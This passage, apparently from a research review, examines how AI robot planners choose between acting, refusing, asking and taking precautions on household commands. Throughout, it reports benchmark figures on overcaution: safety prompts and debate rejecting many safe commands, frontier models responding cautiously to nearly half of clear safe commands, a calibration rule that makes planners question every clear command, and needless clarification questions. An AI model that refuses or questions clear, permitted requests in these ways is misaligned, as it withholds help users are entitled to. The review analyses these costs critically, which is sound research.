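| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, safety prompt | Unsafe, debate | Safe, original | Safe, safety prompt | Safe, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 92.9% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
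| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.4% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.3% | 80.7% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 28.2% |

Debate did better than the safety prompt on both kinds of command. But it still rejected many safe commands, which the original models hardly ever did.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe commands are. Derner's thresholds imply a penalty of 4 for refusing a clear command, compared with 20 for acting on an unsafe one. With GPT-4o, debate catches another 26.7% of unsafe commands and rejects another 15.3% of safe ones. If u is the share of commands that are unsafe, debate breaks even when

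20 × 0.267 × u = 4 × 0.153 × (1 − u),

which gives a u of about 10%. Few homes would have that many unsafe commands. If the robot asked about the commands that only the debate flags, instead of refusing them, the break-even share would fall to about 3%. Debate may also do better in a real home than these figures suggest, because the researchers' safe test commands closely resemble unsafe ones.

The choice of models also matters, but Wang and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that a strong critic is essential. For one team of debaters, using GPT-3.5 as the critic led to the rejection of 93.5% of unsafe commands and 12.2% of safe ones. Using the newer GPT-4o mini led to the rejection of 92.0% and 29.5%, respectively. A debate also takes 10 to 15 seconds, which is acceptable before a risky task but tiresome before every task.

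The debate can only end in "safe" or "unsafe", and neither verdict resolves "put the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls. If the verdict is "unsafe", the robot refuses a reasonable request. If it is "safe", a separate planner still has to pick the right bowl.

### Four possible responses

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, score refusing, asking and taking precautions separately. The part of their benchmark that concerns decisions from a single image has 1,092 examples, each with one of four correct responses:

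- **Proceed:** the task is safe and the robot has the information it needs.
- **Refuse:** the goal is harmful.
- **Clarify:** the robot needs missing information before it acts.
- **Constrain:** the task is acceptable but needs explicit precautions, such as turning a blade away from the person receiving a knife.

GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios, a video generator made videos of them, and GPT-5.6 selected and checked frames. Human experts and GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the answers separately, and the experts re-examined any that either had doubted. They revised 59 examples and removed 55. Most images come with several commands, so the correct response can differ for the same scene. Generated images allow tests of rare dangers, but they may differ from what a robot's camera would show.

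The team tested 16 models, including six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and several open models built for robots. The prompt defined all four responses. To get full credit, a model had to choose the right response, identify the risk or the missing information, and propose a suitable next step. A request for clarification also needed a useful question, and a constrained response had to include at least half of the expected precautions. The table shows how often selected models got full credit for each correct response.

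| Model | Proceed | Refuse | Clarify | Constrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.5% | 82.4% | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 69.1% | 56.7% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 84.9% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 56.5% | 1.4% | 17.1% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 35.2% | 56.1% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8% | 59.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The closed models did best at refusing, and most of them did worst on precautions. Other tests suggest that precautions are hard. GPT-5 met about 46% of the safety conditions in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests planning in simulated environments. In *CAPSafe* (2026), examples of safe plans consistently helped models complete household tasks safely, while general safety guidelines helped only closed models.

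In Cui and colleagues' single-image tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never chose to proceed with a harmful goal, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.4% of cases. Of the 828 commands that called for some kind of caution, Claude proceeded with about 38 (5%). It gave the wrong cautious response, or no usable one, to another 131 (16%), for example by refusing when it should have asked. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were about 54 (7%) and 157 (19%). The paper doesn't fully break down which responses the models confused with each other.

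The opposite error, responding cautiously to a safe, clear command, was more common. Claude did this for 49.2% of such commands and GPT-6 Astra for 41.7%. Ambiguous labels explain little of this, since three experts who relabeled a sample accepted an alternative response for only 4% of these commands. The small Qwen3.5-4B was cautious about only 1.9% of the safe, clear commands, but it proceeded with 64.7% of the commands that called for caution.

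### Does safety training favor refusing over asking?

*EmbodiSafety* is one of the few studies that test the same models on both refusing dangerous commands and asking about unclear ones. TRUST-NAV also separates refusing from asking, but its "reject" option is for impossible commands, not dangerous ones. Derner gave the same models both ambiguous and unsafe commands but reports average penalties, so the two skills are hard to compare.

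Of the 15 models that Cui and colleagues scored in full, 14 did better on harmful goals than on missing information. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model that correctly chooses to clarify must also ask a good question to get full credit. GPT-6 Astra got full credit in only 56.7% of the cases that called for clarification, but its scores imply that it chose to clarify in at least 70% of them. The experts also accepted more than one response for 18% of the "clarify" examples they relabeled, compared with 2% of the "refuse" examples, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable alternatives.

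HomeGuard-8B, a model built to recognize risks in household tasks, was good at refusing dangerous commands but very poor at asking about unclear ones. This doesn't show that safety training makes models refuse instead of asking, because the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B had just as large a gap, and the study didn't include a version of HomeGuard from before its safety training.

Cui and colleagues test this more directly by training two Qwen models on about 40,000 examples. About 30,000 of these concern single images and are split roughly evenly among the four responses.

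| Model | Proceed | Refuse | Clarify | Constrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, before | 68.6% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, after | 64.4% | 73.0% | 33.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 89.8% | 59.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 78.0% | 74.5% | 36.7% | 23.5% |

The smaller model improved most at refusing, but the larger one improved more at asking (36.7 points) than at refusing (14.8 points). Both were still much better at refusing than at asking. Safety training can therefore teach a planner to ask as well as refuse, at least when many of the training examples call for a question. The study didn't test whether training on refusals alone makes a planner refuse unclear commands too.

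## Which ambiguities can be seen only in the scene?

Some ambiguities depend on details that a planner's list of objects leaves out, such as where the user is sitting, what they are pointing at, or what is behind another object. A planner that reads only the list can miss these ambiguities or treat a clear command as ambiguous. Systems that look at the scene still make many mistakes. On Ambi3D, a set of about 22,000 commands for scanned rooms, the best system was right 66% of the time without training on the set, compared with 53% for calling every command ambiguous.

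### What an object list leaves out

In each case below, the list gives the wrong impression of the command.

| Command | Object list | Scene | Label from the list | Label from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the cup" | Cup | Two identical cups | Clear | Ambiguous |
| "Bring me the mug" | Mug, mug | The user is holding one of the mugs | Ambiguous | Clear |
| "Bring me the left mug" | Left mug, right mug | The user sits facing the robot | Clear | Ambiguous |
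| "Bring me that" | Mug, bowl, book | The user is pointing at the book | Ambiguous | Clear |
| "Bring me the aspirin" | Cough syrup, vitamins | The aspirin is behind the vitamins | Infeasible | Clear |

The cup problem arises when a list records kinds of objects instead of individual objects. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) describes earlier planners that write a step such as "pick(blue_cube)" and leave another program to find a blue cube. If there are two, the planner does not detect the ambiguity. *ProAct-VLM* avoids this by numbering every object in the camera image.

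A planner may not ask which object the user means even when it has information about both. The planner in *SG-CoT* (2026) searches a database of the objects in the scene and their arrangement, but if the search returns two red blocks, the planner may still pick one arbitrarily. Images don't solve this either, since the models that Yeke and colleagues tested were given a picture of each scene and still usually acted when they should have abstained.

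A more detailed list would fix some of these cases, for example by including the fact that the user is holding a mug. But the designer would have to predict which details users' commands will depend on.

### Whose left?

"Left" can mean the robot's left, the user's left or an object's own left. If a sofa faces the robot, the sofa's right side is on the robot's left, so "the plant right of the sofa" could mean a plant on either side of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, asked five older models where objects were without mentioning a viewpoint, and 95–100% of the models' answers did not state one.

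The team then trained one of the models, Qwen 2.5-VL, to describe each position from both the camera's viewpoint and the reference object's. They tested it on a simulated robot in six arrangements, with ten trials each. When the sofa faced the robot, the trained model found the right plant in all ten trials, compared with none for the original model. Across all six arrangements, training raised the success rate from 57% to 78%.

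In these figures, the sofa's own right counts as the correct reading, although a user might mean the right side as they see it. The training also made the model worse at following a clear command. When a wheelchair faced away from the robot, its right and the robot's right were the same, but the trained model succeeded in only five of ten trials, compared with all ten for the untrained model.

A robot could use the two descriptions to decide whether to ask. If both pick out the same plant, it can act, and if they pick out different plants, it should ask which one the user means.

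### Ambi3D

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ambi3D, a dataset of 22,081 commands for 703 scanned indoor scenes. A model is given a scene and a command, and classifies the command as ambiguous or unambiguous. Three annotators had to agree on each label, and 52.5% of the commands are labelled ambiguous.

| Type | Share of ambiguous commands | Example | Source of the ambiguity |
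|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 46% | "Open the kitchen cabinets" | Several cabinets fit |
| Action | 20% | "Adjust the pillow on the bed" | Fluff it, straighten it or move it? |
| Attribute | 19% | "Move the comfortable couch closer to the wall" | Comfort is a matter of opinion |
| Spatial | 15% | "Move the chair near the table" | Several chairs are near it |

Ding and colleagues call action ambiguity "execution ambiguity", because the object is clear but the verb isn't. The other three types are referential, so the object is unclear. The dataset also has clear commands that look ambiguous, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a room full of chairs. A model that flags every command whose object has duplicates in the scene would get these wrong.

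The team tested six models built for 3D scenes and four built for images or video. The next table shows some of them and AmbiVer, the team's own system. The share of ambiguous commands flagged combines the paper's scores for the four types.

| Model | Correct overall | Ambiguous commands flagged | Clear commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiVer | 66.2% | 64.8% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA-3D | 64.2% | 73.2% | 45.7% |
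| LLaVA-Video | 57.9% | 91.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.8% | 37.4% | 21.8% |
| Robin3D | 48.5% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 48.1% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

Most of the models were heavily biased toward one answer. LLaVA-Video labeled nearly every command ambiguous and LLaVA-NeXT-Video labeled nearly every command clear, so neither distinguished the two kinds well. The video models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models now exist.

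### How AmbiVer gathers views and decides

AmbiVer works from a video of the room and a record of where the camera was:

1. A program splits the command into its action, target, attributes and relations.
2. It picks about 100 frames, adding a new one only when the camera has moved or turned far enough.
3. It builds a 3D model of the room and draws a map of it from above.
4. An object detector looks for the target in each of the chosen frames.
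5. The program merges detections that seem to show the same object from different angles.
6. It keeps up to six candidates, with one good picture of each.
7. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, reads the command, the map and the pictures. It labels the command clear or ambiguous, gives its reasons and can suggest a question.

Without the merging step, one mug filmed from two sides could count as two mugs. Removing the step lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 58.6%. For each detection, the program draws a line from the camera through the object. It merges two detections if their lines pass within 30 cm of each other, the angle between the lines is at most 60°, and the objects' sizes in the two pictures are similar enough.

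The 30 cm limit could also merge two real mugs side by side into one. AmbiVer did worst on instance ambiguity, catching 53.6% of those commands, compared with 87.6% for attribute ambiguity. Ding and colleagues say it missed duplicates because identical objects are hard to tell apart in the pictures, but the merging rule may also contribute.

Removing the map lowered accuracy to 57.0%, removing the close-up pictures lowered it to 60.7%, and removing both lowered it to 54.0%. Since AmbiVer uses Qwen3-VL to make its decision, the fairest measure of its benefit is the gain over Qwen3-VL alone, about 9 percentage points. AmbiVer takes 7.5 seconds per command, mostly to detect objects.

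The gap mostly disappeared after training. When the team fine-tuned the other models on Ambi3D and tested them in 54 new rooms, the models scored 77–83%, compared with 84.8% for AmbiVer, which was presumably fine-tuned too because its score also rose sharply. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had flagged almost nothing before training, became the best of the other models at 82.8%. Some of this improvement could come from wording. A language model wrote many of the ambiguous commands with verbs such as "handle" and "adjust", and a trained model could learn to flag those without using any information about the room. Training a model on the commands alone would show how much of the improvement comes from wording.

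Ding and colleagues also tried the untrained models on 2,079 commands for seven scenes from another collection. AmbiVer scored 71.5% and the next best model 64.1%. But 64.3% of these commands are clear, so a program that labeled every command clear would have beaten every model except AmbiVer.

### Pointing at an object

Pointing can make an incomplete command clear, though people seldom point exactly at their target. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) combines the direction of the finger with the words. A vision-language model proposes objects that fit the command and gives each a confidence. For each one, the program then estimates how likely a person who meant that object would be to point in the observed direction, allowing for errors in how people judge direction and distance. It multiplies this likelihood by the model's confidence and rescales the results to add up to 1.

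Suppose the confidence based on the words is 0.45 for each of two mugs and 0.10 for a bowl, and the pointing scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, in the same order. The products are 0.09, 0.27 and 0.09, and normalizing them gives final probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second mug is now the most likely target, even though the mugs tied on the words alone and the bowl had the highest pointing score.

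In 100 real scenes, this method identified the right object 83% of the time, compared with 46% without the pointing direction and 51% without the words and visual context.

The robot then compares the value of acting with the value of asking a yes-or-no question. In one trial, it asked a question when the two leading bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The program drops unlikely candidates and rescales the rest, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. If the right bottle is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts c, then acting is worth 0.57 and a question that separates the bottles is worth 1 − c. The robot should therefore ask if c is below 0.43.

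Allowing questions raised planning success from 83.3% to 91.7%, a gain of only two successes in 24 trials. Most of the benefit came from combining words and pointing, which required nothing extra from the user.

### "Take that for me"

A robot can't use a gesture it doesn't see. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) gave a household robot microphones so that it could locate a voice and turn to look at the speaker. The robot had already explored the room and mapped 114 objects, so it could consider objects outside its current view.

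The system, MIEL, makes three estimates of how likely it is that the user means each object. It bases the first on how well the words match the object's name and picture, and the second on how close the object is to the line from the user's eye through their wrist. The third uses the Japanese word for "this" or "that", which indicates whether the object is near the speaker, near the listener or far from both. MIEL multiplies the three estimates and passes the five most likely objects to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o can't identify the target, it asks one question and the system tries again. If that fails too, the robot takes the most likely object.

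Oyama and colleagues tested 30 commands, each with three amounts of detail.

| Command | MIEL, no question | MIEL, one question allowed | Person, no question | Person, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

Questions helped most when the command gave the least information. Even people needed to ask them when the command referred to an object only as "that". But MIEL's questions were often poor. GPT-4o repeatedly asked what the object was used for, which did little to narrow down the candidates. When the command said only "that", the right object was also missing from the top five candidates more than half the time before any question was asked. In those cases, GPT-4o was choosing a question based on a set of objects that didn't include the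 right one.

Microphones also helped when the user started out of view, raising overall success from 32% to 53%. They located the speaker in every trial, but may not do so in a noisy home. The system also fails if someone has moved an object since the robot mapped the room.

### Exploring before choosing an object

"I'm thirsty" doesn't name an object. AIDE, which Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026) present in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, looks for something that would meet the need before it chooses an object. For a new request, GPT-5 suggests what kind of object would help, and other programs search the image for it. For familiar kinds of request, a faster part of the system compares the objects in view with stored pictures of useful ones.

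If the best match scores above 0.85, the robot goes to that object. If a wider search finds a match above 0.75, the object may be in view but too far away to identify, so the robot approaches the most promising area. Otherwise, it chooses a place where the object might be hidden. A real robot found a Coke in the fridge when a user asked for something cold to drink.

Xu and colleagues tested AIDE on two sets of 200 requests with images. It planned correctly for 83% of requests with generated images and 88% with real ones, compared with 30% and 34% for GPT-5 alone. When the object wasn't detectable in the image, AIDE chose the right place to look in 64–65% of cases, compared with 10–12% for GPT-5.

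These results show that AIDE can find a suitable object, but not that it finds the one the user wants. If there is water on the table and juice in the fridge, exploring reveals both, but only the user knows which is better. AIDE isn't designed to ask about such preferences.

### Choosing a useful question

Once the robot has found several candidates, it needs a question that separates them. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose the question with the highest information gain, which measures how much uncertainty the answer should remove. If N objects are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits. The gain from asking about an attribute such as color is

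gain = log₂ N − sum over answers v of (Nᵥ / N) × log₂ Nᵥ,

where Nᵥ is the number of objects that fit answer v.

Suppose there are four cups. Two are red and two are blue, and three are tall and one is short. The starting uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Either answer about color leaves two cups, or 1 bit, so

gain from color = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

With height, there is a three-in-four chance that three cups remain and a one-in-four chance that only one does:

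gain from height = 2 − (3/4 × log₂ 3 + 1/4 × 0) ≈ 0.81 bits.

So the robot should ask about color, but this is only an advantage if it can ask again. If it has to guess after one answer, it has a 50% chance of success with either question. If it can keep asking two-way questions until one cup remains, it needs two questions if it starts with color and an average of 2.25 if it starts with height.

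When several attributes have the same gain, Terashima and colleagues pick the one that people find easiest to answer. They had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close the picture, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books and drinks, color for cups, and shape for stuffed toys. Size ranked last for all six kinds of object. So if color and size divide a group of cups equally well, the robot should ask about color.

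The team compared this method with two others, one in which Gemini 3.0 Pro could write any question and one in which it had to pick a single attribute to ask about. The test used only those of the dataset's 120 scenes in which one well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the target.

| Method | Target identified after one answer | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, then ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |
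| Any question | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| One attribute chosen by the model | 73.7% | 1.97 |

People found unrestricted questions the hardest to answer, but these still worked better than questions about an attribute the model had chosen. Terashima and colleagues didn't test information gain without the ease ranking, so their results don't show how much the survey added. They also removed objects that the model had failed to detect. A real robot that fails to detect the user's cup might leave it out of its question.

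### When looking should come before asking

Whether a robot should look around or ask the user depends partly on which of the two can supply the missing information. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) also lists how much effort another observation would take, how likely it is to settle the question, whether the robot can undo the action, and how much harm a mistake would do.

A simple rule combines the first two. Suppose looking has a penalty L and settles the matter with probability q, while asking has a penalty A and always settles it. Looking first and asking only if necessary has an average penalty of L + (1 − q)A, so it is better than asking at once when L is less than qA. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 0.1 for looking, the robot should look first when looking has more than a 10% chance of settling the matter.

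In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, a robot arm with a camera had to find objects in nine scenes. Its planner could move the camera, ask a question or choose an object. It resolved all nine scenes, while two versions that could ask but not move the camera resolved seven.

In one scene, the user wanted the first volume of a book, and the robot took 16 new views to find the volume number when one question would have been enough. At a penalty of 0.1 per view, those views would have added up to 1.6, more than the penalty for the question. A robot can't predict that it will need 16 views, but it can lower its estimate of q after each one that doesn't help, and ask once looking is no longer worthwhile.

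The versions with a fixed camera failed in two scenes, and in both the requested medicine was out of view. In one, both versions asked about the boxes they could see, and the user's answers led them to a wrong box. A wrong answer is especially likely when the right object isn't among the options. The robot should therefore look around before it asks the user to choose from a list, although proving that an object is absent takes a much longer search.

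Even when the robot still has to ask the user a question, looking more closely first can improve it. With three medicine boxes in view, one version with a fixed camera asked whether the user meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". After moving the camera to read the labels, the robot could ask about the medicines by name, which is easier to answer and probably safer.

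## How often do planners ask when the command is already clear?

How often a planner asks about clear commands depends at least as much on its decision method as on its model. GPT-4 asked questions about 1% of clear commands with introspective planning and 36.5% with KnowNo. In a test from November 2026, one decision rule stopped two recent models from carrying out any clear command. Short commands are also difficult because people leave out details they expect the listener to fill in. A planner that can't fill them in may ask, write no plan, or write a wrong one.

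### What makes a short command clear

A command can omit a detail and still be clear if earlier dialogue, common sense, or the robot's surroundings supply it. "Put it in the microwave" is clear if the user has just asked for the ceramic mug. Nobody needs to add that soup should stay in its bowl while it heats. "Bring me the mug" is clear if there is only one mug.

If a user says "heat the soup" in a kitchen with one bowl of soup and a microwave, a planner can fail in three ways.

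| Failure | What the robot does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needless question | Asks "Which soup?" | Answer |
| Empty plan | Nothing | Notice, and rephrase the command |
| Wrong plan | Heats the milk | Stop the robot or undo the result |

Asking about a command that is already clear is usually a planner's mildest failure. It is also easy to miss, because some benchmarks, such as RoboAbstention, contain no clear commands, and others measure only whether the robot finished the task.

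### When the decision rule causes the questions

Methods built to catch ambiguous or infeasible commands tend to stop robots from acting on some clear ones too. The risk scores in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* kept the robot from acting on about a fifth of clear commands. With Derner's method, which combines ten labels with the model's numerical ratings, models executed 72% of clear household commands on average, compared with 92% when the same models simply chose between executing, asking and refusing.

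Derner's penalties still favor the cautious method (0.28 per command against 0.83), but 58% of the test commands were problem commands. If the robot asked a question every time it didn't execute a clear command, the cautious method's average penalty is 0.20 higher on clear commands and about 1.08 lower on problem commands. Its overall penalty is then lower only where problem commands make up more than about 16% of the total. Over a third of the problem commands in the test were also unsafe, probably a far larger share than in a home, so the real threshold is likely to be higher.

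A simpler rule that used only the ten labels did much worse. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4, both without reasoning, it never executed a clear command. The cause is a small correction. Ten identical labels don't prove that the label is right, so the program adds a small number ν to the count for each of the four labels before it calculates probabilities:

P(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν) when all ten labels are "clear".

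The robot asks even when Haiku answers "clear" ten times out of ten. The calibration examples gave a ν of 0.562 for Haiku, so P(clear) is then about 0.862 and each of the other labels gets about 0.046. The penalties for acting on an ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe command are 5, 3 and 20, so acting has an average penalty of 0.046 × 28 ≈ 1.29, compared with 1 for asking.

The robot acts on a unanimous "clear" only if ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417), and Gemma's value was 0.447. When Derner repeatedly resampled the calibration examples, Gemma's value exceeded the limit 51% of the time. Above the limit, the robot questioned every clear command, while below it the robot acted on most of them. Adding the ratings solved the problem, and the average penalty on the TRUST-NAV commands fell from 0.49 to 0.13 for Haiku and 0.09 for Gemma.

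### Details that an earlier instruction supplies

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models use earlier instructions to fill in a missing detail. A model places colored blocks on a grid by writing coordinates. Some instructions leave out a color or a number, which a listener would naturally assume matches the structure just built. For example, if the speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it, the second stack should also have three blocks.

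Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. Pia leaves out a detail only when this assumption is right. Lisa also leaves out details when it is wrong, as it is for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn which speaker to trust. A correct structure adds 10 points, a wrong one subtracts 10, and each question subtracts 5.

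If the model's guess is right with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 points on average, while asking is worth 5 because the answers are reliable. The model should therefore ask only when p is below 75%. It should ask Lisa about her incomplete instructions but, once it has learned the difference, not ask Pia.

The points below are calculated from the other columns, for a session of 40 instructions.

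| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Ideal builder | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

Gemini asked about almost every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but ended with fewer points. Most of its questions to Pia were unnecessary, because in a separate experiment without questions it followed the context correctly on about 89% of her incomplete instructions.

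In that experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, and Gemini's were 0.28 points lower. But neither model asked Lisa noticeably more questions, so the useful information in the ratings didn't affect the decision to ask.

People made the distinction better. The 40 participants who asked anything (half of the total) asked questions after 27.5% of Pia's instructions and 37.1% of Lisa's. They too questioned Pia more than necessary, although they never received an answer. Their rates can't be compared directly with the planners' because people lost no points for asking.

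In a pilot that did not penalize questions, the models asked about nearly every incomplete instruction. Few robot prompts penalize questions, so home users might be asked questions at a rate closer to the pilot's. But all three models now have successors, which may use context better.

### Shorter commands and worse plans

In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of omission in household tasks. They took detailed instructions from ALFRED, an older dataset, and removed details that a person wouldn't need. "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread", and "take the cup from the fridge" became "take the cup". They kept a pair of long and short instructions only if three people independently agreed that the task was unchanged and the short version was unambiguous. This left 1,303 pairs, which they ran in a simulated home with four vision-language models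 and two planning systems, ProgPrompt and ReAct.

| Planner | Success, full command | Success, short command | Empty plans, full command | Empty plans, short command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 18.0% |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8% | 35.2% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| InternVL-3 | 38.5% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% | 15.4% | 21.6% |
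| ReAct | 31.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, success fell by 19.65% (8.0 percentage points) relative to the full commands, and empty plans rose by 54.10% (5.5 percentage points). The relative increase in empty plans is so large mainly because some planners rarely wrote them when given the full commands.

These results don't measure over-asking, because Qu and colleagues describe no action for asking a question and report no count of questions. A planner that wrote an empty plan might have asked a question if it could, but it might equally have given up or failed to produce usable steps. For Qwen2.5-VL, success fell about twice as far as empty plans rose, so many of the extra failures were probably wrong plans rather than empty ones. In one case, a robot washed a cabbage correctly when told to do it "in the sink" but went to the faucet when the command didn't mention the sink.

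Some of the shortened commands also allow more actions than the originals did. "Cook the tomato in the microwave" became "cook the tomato", which makes the stove a reasonable choice. Qu and colleagues don't explain whether a robot that used the stove would pass. If it would fail, part of the drop is an artifact of the scoring.

Shortening the commands reduced success more for larger models. The relative fall was 4.2% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL, 10.9% for the 32B version and 34.7% for the 72B version. Qu and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on the extra wording. But the 3B model completed only 1.9% of the tasks with full commands, so its success rate had almost no room to fall, and the 72B model was still the best of the three on short commands.

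The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 270 runs, success fell from 77.8% with full commands to 45.9% with short ones. In a separate test, the full command was to put two earphones "from red and blue cubes" on the table, and the short one mentioned only "the earphones". Success fell from five runs in ten to one in ten. Qu and colleagues partly blame similar-looking objects, so the short command may have been less clear than intended.

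The proposed fix adds instructions to the prompt to focus on the target object and its final state, assume nothing the command doesn't specify, and ignore details the task doesn't need. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the relative drop in success from full to short commands shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%. Success on full commands also fell, from 43.5% to 40.0%. If the 11.3% drop is measured from that lower figure, success on short commands rose from 28.4% to about 35.5%, and roughly a third of the reduction in the gap came from doing worse on full commands.

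The fix might work differently in a planner that can ask questions. A rule against assuming anything could lead it to ask which appliance should heat the bread, and the test would not have detected this.

### What people and models ask about

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* that people playing a Minecraft building game left many ambiguous phrases unquestioned. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives text instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks. In about 100 of these conversations, experts had marked 40 phrases as having more than one possible referent, along with 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation.

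The ambiguous phrases and the questions hardly overlapped. Madge and colleagues found only one ambiguous phrase that came close to the subject of a later question. This is partly to be expected, because many of the phrases were remarks like "that's perfect" or "like this?", where the meaning of "that" or "this" didn't matter.

Builders asked instead about missing task details, such as the color of the blocks or the direction of a row. They also tried to save time by asking whether a pattern would repeat. Often they built something first and then asked, "like that?" This makes sense in Minecraft, where blocks are quick to remove, but it would work poorly for a task like cutting a cake, which can't be undone.

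The language models received the conversation up to a selected point and then replied as the builder. They asked about ambiguous references more often than people did. Of 16 phrases that could refer to different objects or places, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five, and the human builders asked about none. When the architect in one conversation mentioned "the previous one", the human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work, whereas a model asked which of two readings the architect meant. The human builders tended to build first and check afterward, which none of the models did.

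The prompt probably encouraged these questions, because it required the builder model to include one if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required format had a space for it. Madge and colleagues also chose points where something might need clarifying, so the results don't show how often models question ordinary clear instructions. Nor did they test whether the models' questions improved the building. The comparison shows that ambiguous phrases are a poor predictor of when people ask, so a planner that questions every such phrase would ask about many things that a person wouldn't.

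### Combining accuracy and questions in one score

A designer who wants fewer needless questions has to decide how many mistakes a question is worth. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a score called clarification utility:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

Each question in effect counts as an extra step in which the robot achieves nothing. A robot that gets 90 of 100 steps right and asks 50 questions has a utility of 90/150 = 0.60. A second robot that gets 70 of 100 steps right and asks 10 questions scores higher, at 70/110 ≈ 0.64, although it makes three times as many mistakes. The first robot would need to get about 95 steps right to match that score.

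Few users would agree with that ranking if the mistakes mattered. With a penalty of 5 for each mistake and 1 for each question, the first robot's total penalty is 100 and the second's is 160. This weighting is even harsher on questions than Derner's scheme, which doesn't penalize useful ones.

As a robot improves, its questions must also help more often to raise its score. An extra question raises the score only if its chance of turning a failure into a success is greater than the robot's current utility. At a utility of 0.3, more than three in ten questions must turn a failure into a success, and at 0.9, more than nine in ten must. A perfect robot that asks one question per step scores 0.5, the same as a robot that never asks and is wrong half the time.

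He and colleagues used the score in a simulated home, where a robot watches a simulated person over several days. At each of 12 hourly steps, the robot infers what the person is doing and what help would be useful, and it can ask about either before acting. The person doesn't give an explicit command at every step, so this is only indirect evidence of how often planners ask when a command is clear.

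The team compared eight ways of deciding when to ask. A model with two examples in its prompt was accurate but asked the most. Two trained versions were also accurate and asked less. They often started with many questions and asked fewer as they gained history with the person. A method that reasons about its uncertainty had high utility scores on several later days despite lower average accuracy, as one would expect when the score favors asking less.

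Utility also doesn't distinguish needless questions from necessary ones. The reward that He and colleagues used to train their main version is more informative because it separates four outcomes. The robot gets 1 for correctly acting without a question, −1 for failing to ask when it should have, 1 − c for a necessary question and −c for a needless one, where c is the penalty for asking. Publishing how often each outcome occurred would show designers how much the robot over-asks, which utility alone can't do.

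### How many questions will people accept?

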